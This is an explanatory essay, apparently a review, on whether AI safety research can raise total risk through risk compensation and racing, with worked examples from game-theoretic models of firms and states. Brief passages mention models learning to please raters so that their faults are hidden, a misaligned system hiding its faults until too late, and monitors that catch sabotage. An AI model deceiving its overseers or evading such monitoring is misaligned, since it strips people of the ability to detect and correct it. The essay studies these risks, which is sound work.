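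The defender was right that a harm doesn't disappear because it passes through somebody else's decision, but the extra step adds uncertainty. A virus filter certainly blocks some requests, but estimating its effect on the release date means guessing what executives will do. The slogan is therefore a reasonable starting point for a researcher who knows little about how a company decides, but it is a poor excuse if the researcher knows that the company is waiting for the filter.

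The same critic was more worried that progress on visible problems makes the hidden ones worse, and gave learning from human feedback as the main example. A familiar version of this worry is that the model learns to please its raters, which makes its faults harder for them to notice. This could do harm even if nobody would have delayed release. With the impatient leaders in the worked example, the fix stops being worthwhile if it adds more than 8.6 points to the hidden risk.

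The essay *When is AI safety research harmful* also warns that safety research can lead to the deployment of systems that only look safe, but it finds the effect milder if safety failures are continuous, so that a slightly safer system fails slightly less badly. In that case, more safety research is better overall. The danger is greater if a system is either safe or catastrophic, because people may then deploy it after a fix that is nearly sufficient but doesn't prevent the catastrophe.

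A participant in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, extended the worry to neglected problems. A movement to solve them could produce people whose jobs and status depend on having good solutions, and who then make it harder to agree on a pause in AI development. If this is right, working on hidden problems is not the safe choice Dai takes it to be. The participant suggested only saying from the start that the problems may not be solvable in time without a long pause.

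### Obedient systems in the wrong hands

The AI researcher Stephen Casper doubts the value of technical alignment for a different reason. He argues that alignment is sufficient for safety only if the people who control AI systems are reliably well-meaning and responsible, and if AI's complex effects on society as a whole don't cause a catastrophe. Nuclear technology, for example, already does what its users want, whether they want to generate electricity or destroy a city, but the world is still in danger because of its institutions.

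Casper adds that better alignment could make matters worse by speeding up development and making AI more effective for people who misuse it. He would prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. These problems are visible, since any minister can understand that a hostile state might use AI as a weapon. Yet companies keep releasing models while the problems remain unsolved, which counts against the first step of Dai's argument.

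In the best reply, a commenter argued that alignment can be necessary without being sufficient. Inventing the strictest containment for dangerous viruses wasn't a waste of time, even though some laboratories study them with inadequate containment. One group can develop containment while another campaigns for laboratories to use it. Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist, but said his complaint was that the leading companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.

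The underlying disagreement is factual. Casper thinks existing alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough, so he sees little safety benefit from further progress to offset the extra speed. The commenter expects future systems to be much harder to align. Casper doesn't estimate how much alignment research speeds up development, and Christiano's rough calculation suggested that safety researchers only slightly affect the pace of the whole field.

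### When safety research slows the careful companies

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a conclusion similar to Dai's, but its concern is that safety research will slow down the wrong companies, not that it will speed up release, as Dai fears. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.)

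The essay has four premises: companies with more capable AI improve it faster; careful companies progress more slowly than reckless ones; reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe; and without a strong policy movement, careful companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend. It concludes that whenever researchers find that models need another safeguard, the careful companies slow down, while the reckless ones pull ahead, attract investors and use their better models to build the next ones. With less outside research, the essay argues, the careful companies would rely on their own safeguards, lose less time and still have a chance of leading.

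The author considers the second premise perhaps the weakest, but defends it by saying that safety tests use computing power, that failed tests force companies to retrain their models, and that careful companies may refuse profitable contracts. The author cites as an example Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

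The essay itself raises the best reply, which is that even the worst companies may adopt some of the research. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to lead, and the probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful one leads and 30 per cent if the reckless one does. The average risk is then 20 per cent. If research lowers both probabilities by 5 percentage points, it reduces the average risk as long as the careful company's chance of leading stays above 25 per cent. If the reckless company adopts none of the research, that chance has to stay above 40 per cent.

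The essay answers that financial incentives make wide adoption less likely. But those incentives favour any safeguard that makes a product easier to sell, so the essay's argument is most convincing for costly tests of dangers that customers don't notice. The essay also considers whether accidents would set reckless companies back, but argues that a misaligned system might hide its faults until it was too late.

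The essay is mostly about safety results that give a careful company more work before release, such as a test that exposes a new danger. Dai is mostly concerned with results that let the company go ahead, such as a filter that removes the danger. The essay recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, so that the same rules slow every company. Such rules would prevent reckless companies from gaining a lead by skipping safeguards, but they would also make Dai's first premise truer, because every company would have to fix the visible faults that the rules named. One published solution could then allow all of them to release their models with the hidden faults still in place.

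## When can making a technology safer raise the total risk?

The usual example of risk compensation comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required manufacturers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without such devices, but Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. The trends suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents. One would expect this pattern if drivers responded to the extra protection by taking less care.

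Later studies mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. A better test is to count deaths outside the car, because a seat belt can affect a pedestrian only by changing how somebody drives. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, did this for every US state from 1983 to 1997. They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year and found no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They suspected that some earlier studies had confused cause and effect, because people are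 more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent, again with little sign of harm to others. But when they gave more weight to populous states, most versions of the calculation showed more deaths outside the car after a state tightened an existing law. The offset on ordinary roads is probably small but may not be zero.

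Safety improvements may increase risk-taking more on racetracks than on ordinary roads. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, as especially strong evidence that drivers offset much of the safety benefit. The essay suggests this may be because racing drivers gain more by taking risks. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while a commuter who drove as if crashes were harmless would save only a few minutes.

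If being first is worth a lot, an AI developer is more like the racing driver. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Reckless drivers also risk being hurt themselves, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the developer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for exploring AI competition, names competition, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation as reasons to expect more risk compensation in new technologies. The seat belt studies therefore can't show that the offset in AI will be small, though they do show that nobody should assume it is complete.

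### The safety-performance tradeoff

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) start *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government, but several years later the systems on the market are just as risky as before.

They start with a curve on a graph of safety against performance, which shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. The curve slopes downwards because a company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. Each company picks a point on the curve. A safety breakthrough lifts the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But more capable systems also become less risky than before, so a company that wants to beat its rivals may move along the new curve, giving up safety for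 performance.

Suppose a hypothetical company can build a modest, a strong or a top system, with a 5, 8 or 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that anything beyond the top system would be far too expensive. A safety breakthrough then halves these risks to 2.5, 4 and 5 per cent. If the company was selling the modest system and keeps selling it, its risk falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If it moves up to the strong system, its risk falls only to 4 per cent. If it moves up to the top system, it gets better performance at the same 5 per cent risk as before.

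A company that was already selling the top system can't move up to a more capable one, a limit Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. The company therefore keeps the whole safety gain, and its risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent.

In the model, a small safety gain does the most good at companies that care little about safety, because they already sell the most capable system they can. Cautious companies have been holding back, so they are likely to respond to a small gain by selling a more capable system. Only a large gain is sure to make them safer. In the example, if the breakthrough cut the risk of the top system to 2 per cent, the cautious company would end up safer than before, whatever it chose to sell.

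The finding is about how much a company's risk changes, and is not evidence in favour of careless companies. In the example, the careless company gains more from the breakthrough only because it started with a 10 per cent risk, and it ends up no safer than a cautious company that has given up its entire gain. The finding is still uncomfortable for researchers, because the companies most willing to adopt a new safeguard may also be the ones where it reduces risk the least.

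In the model, a safety breakthrough can leave the total risk higher than if nobody had made it, but only if two conditions hold. The breakthrough must work at every level of performance, including on systems that companies have so far avoided, and a particular formula must describe how performance determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers the result very unlikely in practice. The first assumption can fail, for example, if a filter designed for one AI system does nothing for the larger system that the company had been afraid to build. On this account, the more realistic worry is that competition will waste the breakthrough's safety benefit.

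A safety result can also move the boundary itself if it has technical spillover and helps researchers build systems that nobody could build before. Even a careless company could then build more capable systems. The model leaves this out, but Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation at the boundary in that case, though probably less than at companies far from it.

Cheaper safety also leaves a developer with more to spend, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what extra resources do in a similar race. Their developers divide computing power between performance and safety. Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

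A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ,

where A measures how productive safety work is, α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Performance in turn grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to a power β.

If α and β are both 0.5, the output of each kind of research is the square root of its input. With θ at 1.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both kinds lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 per cent, because the more capable system is harder to make safe. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19 per cent. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous whenever θ is greater than α/β.

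Jensen and colleagues also ask whether subsidising one careful developer helps, where "careful" means believing that safety is hard to achieve. If that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, the subsidy typically reduces the total risk by more than the same subsidy to a competitor would. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often increases the risk. In the model, a subsidy always helps if it puts the developer so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up, because the developer can then concentrate on safety instead of performance. With a smaller subsidy, the developer may keep racing and have more computing power to do it with.

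### A leader and a laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race between two states competing over a dangerous technology, such as a military use of AI. In this race, making the technology safer raises the total risk by a lot. The full text is a November 2022 draft marked preliminary and not for citation, so its details are provisional.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win the race without danger. Until then, it can wait or deploy a version of the technology, and each attempt wins the race, fails harmlessly or causes a disaster for both sides. Full deployment means using the most powerful version the state can build. A state at level 2 can instead use a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to win but also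 less likely to cause a disaster. If the two states deploy different versions in the same round, the one with the more powerful version goes first.

The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call e, a number between 0 and 1, enmity. An enmity of 0.3 means that losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. States that trust each other have low enmity, because neither thinks the other's victory would be a catastrophe.

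In the main example, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each has a 25 per cent chance of learning enough to move up after a round. A level 2 state that uses the weaker version has a 5 per cent risk of causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of full deployment and look for the least dangerous way two self-interested states could play the game. With enmity at 0.3, there are two tipping points.

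If each full deployment has more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, both states wait. If the laggard catches up before the leader has mastered the technology, both use the weaker version. The leader can tolerate that outcome, so it has no reason to hurry.

Between about 17 and 20 per cent, two states would both gamble on the powerful version if they drew level. To avoid this, the leader tries to end the race early with the weaker version. The laggard still waits because the only version it can build is too dangerous.

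Below about 17 per cent, the laggard finds the gamble worth taking because it would otherwise probably lose. The leader then faces both possible defeat and a possible disaster caused by the laggard, so it deploys its own most powerful version. The leader goes first, so it may win before the laggard can act. Both states are now taking the largest risk they can.

The draft presents these results as graphs. The totals in the table are calculated from the draft's equations with the same parameters, for enmity of 0.3 and 0.6.

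| Risk of disaster in each full deployment | Total risk, low enmity (0.3) | Total risk, high enmity (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Suppose researchers cut the risk of full deployment from 25 to 16 per cent. With low enmity, the total risk rises from 4 to 17 per cent because both states stop waiting. With high enmity, it falls from 27 to 17 per cent because the states were already deploying their most powerful versions at 25 per cent and could not become less cautious. Higher enmity therefore makes a safety gain more likely to help, much as careless companies keep more of a small safety gain in the safety-performance model.

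Safety research can also raise the total risk when enmity is high. If the technology starts out so dangerous that even bitter rivals avoid full deployment, the result can be worse than between friendly states. For example, cutting the technology's risk from 40 to 25 per cent raises the high-enmity total from 8 to 27 per cent. In every row of the table, the total is at least as large under high enmity as under low enmity, so reducing hostility between the states never increases the total risk in this model.

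When enmity is low, it is also hard to undo the damage by continuing the research. Once both states deploy fully, each further safety gain reduces the total risk, but even at a 6 per cent risk per deployment the total is above the initial 4 per cent. It never quite returns to that level because, in the model, the powerful version cannot become safer than the weaker one. Real research has no such limit, and researchers who continued until the powerful version was nearly harmless would leave everyone better off.

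### Making the weaker version safer

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less powerful version, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. Their own model shows when this would work. Imagine that both states have reached level 2 and are waiting. Each has an even chance of losing, so waiting costs e/2 on average. If a state tries the weaker version, the attempt ends the race with probability q, by victory or disaster, and causes a disaster with probability d. Trying is worthwhile when

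q × e/2 > d.

With the example's numbers and low enmity, the left side is 0.5 × 0.15, or 7.5 per cent. The weaker version's risk is only 5 per cent, so both states use it when they draw level. This accounts for all of the 4 per cent total risk in the top rows of the table. If the weaker version's risk had been 8 per cent, both states would have waited until one of them had mastered the technology, and there would have been no risk of disaster.

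So research that cut the weaker version's risk from 8 to 5 per cent would raise the total risk from zero to 4 per cent, because the states would otherwise deploy nothing. The suggestion is still good advice when they would otherwise deploy something more dangerous.

### Why the two models disagree

Trager, Stafford and Dafoe worked on both models, but a harmful safety gain is an edge case in one and appears in the main example of the other, the race between states. This is probably partly because the gain in that race makes only the most powerful version safer, which the states had been avoiding, and leaves the weaker version as dangerous as before. The players also have few options, so a small change in risk can tip a state from waiting to full deployment, with no chance to stop in between.

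Stafford and colleagues report similar patterns when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, when there are more than two states, and when even the highest knowledge level carries some danger. When several outcomes are possible, they choose the least dangerous one, so a real race between states that fail to coordinate could go worse. But they assume that knowledge grows at a fixed rate and that competitors can see each other's knowledge levels. Neither is true of AI companies, because their progress depends on how much they spend and they can hide how much they know.

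The draft's practical example is autonomous weapons. It describes the major military powers as having held back from weapons that choose targets without human involvement, for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. An advance that removed some of these mistakes might persuade a government that the weapons were safe enough to use while serious dangers remained. The same concern applies to AI more generally when people have actually held back from using a capable technology, and a safety improvement leads them to start using it without making it safe enough to justify that change.

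A laggard can be dangerous even without a safety breakthrough. According to the public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is close behind, it takes the risk because it would probably lose by waiting. In that case, catching up can reduce the danger, since a state with more knowledge can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better.

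The online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers only weak evidence that people behave like this. They fitted a simple evolutionary model to the experiment, and it reproduces the players' behaviour with a few strategies that respond to the opponent's last move and to who is ahead. The model makes the behaviour easier to describe but does not strengthen the evidence for it.

### A developer without a rival

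Safety work can raise the total risk even if there is nobody to race. The author of *Notes on risk compensation* shows this with one developer, which chooses how capable a system to deploy after outsiders have done some safety work. Write C for capability and S for the amount of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and rises with safety work. If the developer avoids a catastrophe, it gets C + k, where k is the value it places on life without AI. If it doesn't, it gets nothing. It therefore chooses C to make

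exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

as large as possible.

The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI if S is less than k. When k is zero, the developer cares only about AI and raises capability exactly in step with safety, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 63 per cent however much safety work anyone does. It is more plausible that k is positive. The developer then deploys nothing when there has been little safety work, and the chance of catastrophe is zero. As safety work increases, that chance rises towards 63 per cent.

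The author chose the formula behind these figures for its simplicity, and the figures rest on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. If the developer's gains have a limit, the risk eventually falls again. The table shows a case where k is 1 and capability beyond 3 adds nothing.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the developer chooses (C) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
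| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

Aircraft have probably followed a path like this. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly. This limit on useful capability plays the same role as the performance boundary in Trager and colleagues' model.

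The developer is better off at every step down the table, even when catastrophe becomes more likely. Its expected payoff rises from 1 in the top row to about 1.9 in the middle row. A safety gain can't hurt the developer by its own standards, because it has more options than before and picks the one it likes best. A lone developer who shared the public's values and bore all the consequences would therefore increase the risk only when the benefits justified it. This isn't guaranteed when there is a rival. In the race between states, each side chooses what is best for itself given what the other is doing, and both can end up worse off than if the technology had stayed too dangerous to use.

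Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) is more encouraging about the same sort of choice. Redwood, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, considers a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and calls this amount the developer's safety budget. Better safety technology gives the developer more safety for the same budget. For instance, a developer that accepts a 20 per cent slowdown might replace a monitoring system that catches half of all sabotage attempts with one that catches three-quarters and causes the same slowdown.

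This works if the budget stays the same. A developer that aims for a fixed level of risk might instead keep catching half of the attempts with a cheaper version of the new system and use the rest of the gain to move faster. The post does not show which of these a real company would do. The answer matters less for what the post calls a rushed reasonable developer, which shares the values of the people who want safety and hurries only because of outside pressure, such as a dangerous competitor a year behind. If it uses a safety gain to move faster, it does so because it thinks the speed prevents something worse.

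Redwood Research notes that the argument has limits. Many developers will adopt safety measures to satisfy regulators, employees or the public, who may have different ideas about what is dangerous. These developers choose measures that are easy to explain and verify, which may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. A weak safeguard may then be enough to get a release approved.

A developer can also overrate its own safeguards. In the one-developer model with k at zero, suppose safety work doubles but the developer believes the system has become four times as safe. It quadruples capability, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 63 to 86 per cent. This increase comes from overrating the new work. A developer that always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is runs a higher risk throughout, but its overconfidence doesn't change whether new safety work raises or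 lowers that risk. One commenter on the essay sensibly concluded that it is worth telling people when they greatly overestimate what a safety project has achieved.

Risk compensation also takes time. A developer needs months or years to build the more capable system that a safeguard has made acceptable, and until then the safeguard reduces the risk. The delay makes the effect hard to measure, since a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a paper learns very little about the following year.

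### Is anyone holding back?

All of these models, like Dai's argument, assume that someone is holding back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI developers were doing so and thought it plausible that they never would, in which case safety work is "purely good in the straightforward way". The author mostly agreed about the systems of the time, which were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but expected this to change once a developer could build something that offered enormous benefits if it worked and a large risk of catastrophe if it didn't. Developers would then have a strong reason to wait, so a safety gain could undo far more restraint.

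The commenter argued that much technical safety work could be valuable even in that future, when simply making systems safer might backfire. If most developers are holding back, the greatest danger comes from whichever one underestimates the risk and presses ahead alone. Much safety work, not just testing models for dangerous abilities, makes such an outlier less likely by helping developers agree on how large the risks are and how far each safeguard reduces them.

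## When does safety progress make restraint easier?

Safety research can give rival companies a reason to hold back together. Suppose two companies could each build a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe. If researchers need ten years to solve the problem, each company must give up ten years of growth to wait, and neither will trust the other to do it. If safety research shortens the wait to ten months, each company gives up little, and a promise to wait is easier to believe.

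In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. They start with pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026. In their model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but a mitigation that only makes a disaster less likely can make pacing impossible.

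### A threshold that rises

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm that races gains one unit of capability per unit of time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that firms can reach without risk of disaster, rises at a fixed speed g, where 0 < g < 1. Once the more capable firm, the leader, passes the threshold, there is some hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the leader pauses after passing the threshold, its system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

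If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, the firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm's profit rises by about 22 per cent when it advances by 0.1 and falls by about 10 per cent when its rival does. By assumption, α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

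Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. In the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually slows down or stops so that it can. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, they advance at speed g, the speed at which the threshold rises. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting.

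A plan is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by departing from it, whatever position they are in. The main theorem covers plans that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the result is:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing forever.
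- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a joint race with joint pacing. Racing firms move faster than pacing firms by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing. Either firm can start one, because a firm that races alone runs the same risk as in a joint race and faces a weaker rival.

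The upper cutoff comes from the choice of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader stays on the threshold until the rival catches up, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so β does not affect the choice. When the hazard exceeds the lost growth, the leader slows down, so racing is no longer the best plan in every position.

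### Lower hazard or faster safety?

This example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.8, which gives a 55 per cent chance of disaster in one unit of time spent above the threshold. The table shows the effects that different kinds of safety progress would have. They are calculated from the theorem using invented numbers and are not results from the paper.

| Safety progress | Hazard | Threshold speed (g) | Lower and upper cutoffs | Possible equilibria |
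|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| A mitigation halves the hazard | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing only |
| The threshold rises faster | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing only |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Racing or pacing (just) |

The hazard is the penalty for running ahead of safety, and 1 − g is the speed that firms give up by pacing. A mitigation reduces the hazard, but firms still give up as much speed by waiting. A faster threshold reduces that loss of speed and does not change the hazard.

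The mitigation's effect depends on what the firms would have done without it. If they would have paced, the mitigation leads them to race above the threshold, and a disaster that would never have happened becomes certain in the long run. If they would have raced anyway, it cuts the chance of disaster in one unit of time from 55 to 33 per cent.

The virus filter in the hypothetical case lowers the hazard if it blocks most dangerous requests to a model that remains risky. If viruses were the model's only danger and the filter makes its knowledge of them harmless, the filter instead raises the threshold to include that model. But g increases only if researchers keep producing threshold-raising results at a faster rate.

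Faster safety progress still gives people more capable systems sooner. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, two pacing firms also speed up from 0.5 to 0.8. In the model this does no harm, because the firms never pass the threshold.

A risk finding could also support restraint. If both firms believed the hazard was 0.4 and a convincing test showed it was 0.8, pacing would become possible when previously only racing was. This example goes beyond the model, which assumes the firms already know the hazard, but the same logic applies because firms hold back only if they believe the danger is real.

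### When both outcomes are possible

Between the two cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the same α, β and g as in the table's first row, but with a hazard that grows with distance above the threshold. One firm is on the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. Against a rival that always races, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3448 times its current rate of profit if it races, and 0.3396 times if it first slows down to the threshold's speed and then races.

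The same slowdown would be worth about 0.370, by the paper's formulas, if the rival would pace after catching up. The leader loses 1.5 per cent if it slows down and the rival keeps racing, and gains 7 per cent if the rival paces too. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down.

Whether firms pause also depends on how far above the threshold they start. The paper's illustrations discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. At that rate, two level firms in the first row of the table would pause only if they were no more than about 0.05 above the threshold. With g at 0.8, they would pause at up to about 0.15 above it. Firms that are already further ahead keep racing, although they would have paced if they had started on the threshold. A single large advance in safety could bring the threshold close enough for these firms to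 wait.

But faster safety progress doesn't always rule out racing. If the hazard grows with a firm's distance past the threshold, and the threshold rises almost as fast as firms can race, a racing firm gets ahead of the threshold only slowly and faces little danger for a long time. Racing can then remain an equilibrium no matter how close g is to 1.

Firms might also respond to each other's past behaviour, for instance by threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. Such threats can support pacing between the cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, they can't sustain permanent pacing because a race is no punishment there, but they might still support partial restraint. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out only if firms discount future profits heavily enough, which in the second row of the table means a rate above 4.6.

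All of these results assume that both firms face the same threshold, know where it is, and cannot move it. A company that invented a safeguard and kept it secret would have a higher threshold than its rival, but the model doesn't cover such a safety lead. In Stafford and colleagues' race between states, by contrast, each side's own knowledge determined what it could deploy safely. The model also doesn't let the firms disagree about where the threshold is, as real companies surely would. On the other hand, the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

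### Can each firm see what the other is doing?

Companies often have more capable models in their laboratories than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the two cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

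In the first row of the table, with the discount rate at 3, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.35 units of time. If a milder mitigation cuts the hazard from 0.8 to 0.6, pacing remains possible, but the longest lag falls to about 0.09. The firms would then have to see each other's progress four times as quickly to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an outside evaluator who works inside the companies and tracks their unreleased models. They give METR, a research group that tests AI systems, as an example.

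*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from two months earlier, examines monitoring and trust in a simpler race. Two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends when the last firm stops. The model has no safety threshold, and a safety improvement can only lower the hazard.

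If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and profits have the same form as before, both stop when the hazard reaches α. A mitigation therefore makes them go further. Suppose α is 0.5 and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent per unit of time. The firms stop after 2.3 units, with a 53 per cent chance of disaster along the way. If a mitigation halves the hazard at every level of capability, they continue for 4.0 units, and the total chance of disaster rises to 63 per cent. They stop at the same hazard level but have been exposed to danger for longer. With profits of this form, a monopolist would stop at the same point, so the increase comes entirely from risk compensation, not from competition.

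Monitoring matters once news of a stop takes time to arrive. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival notices and stops too. For a constant hazard λ above α and a discount rate r, an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops exists if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) ÷ (rα).

In the paper's example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, which gives a limit of 15 units of time. If a mitigation cut the hazard λ from 1 to 0.6, the limit would fall to 7. So in this model too, a safer technology needs faster monitoring.

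Trust matters because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, even when stopping would be in the rival's interest. If both firms have too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop together or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A mitigation raises the level of trust they need to stop together. In the paper's example, when news takes an average of 2.5 units of time to arrive, firms can agree to stop together if each thinks there is at least an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If a mitigation lowers the hazard to 0.6, the formulas give a minimum of 41 per cent.

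Faster monitoring does not always help these suspicious firms. Suppose each thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average, they can still stop together, because each would lose too much by waiting to check on the other. With faster news, each prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so they can no longer stop together. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units. So an evaluator who makes progress somewhat more visible may leave firms worse off if they deeply distrust each other.

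### Does a race leave time for safety research?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, but *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to think that a race slows safety progress. It borrows a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its capability frontier (the level of capability it has reached) stays within its safety range (the level it could develop or deploy safely).

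If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI systems lasts half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Researchers have half as much time to study each generation and use it in their safety work, so they make less progress before the next one arrives. The paper adds that fierce competition gives companies a reason to move people and AI systems from safety work to capability work.

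The paper also argues that a race makes many safety results less useful. A developer can use tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI progress and audits for hidden goals to learn when its frontier is about to leave its safety range, but this knowledge is of little use if the developer cannot stop. Some safeguards work only up to a certain level of capability, so they also depend on somebody holding the frontier below that level.

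The paper sets out an opposing view that safety research needs progress at the frontier. On this view, more capable systems are more useful to study and may eventually do much of the safety research themselves, so a slower race would slow safety research too. But even if each generation of systems makes researchers more productive, a slower race gives them more time with each one. The opposing view defeats the argument only if that extra time hardly matters, for example because researchers quickly learn all they can from a system.

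Suppose we change Fudenberg and Koh's model slightly so that the threshold rises at 0.3 plus 0.4 times the speed of the more capable firm. If the firms race, the threshold rises at 0.7. If they pace, they and the threshold both move at 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, racing is less dangerous than it would be if the threshold always rose at 0.5, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. If safety research depended entirely on frontier progress, firms that kept to the threshold could not advance at all.

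### Can competition pay for safety?

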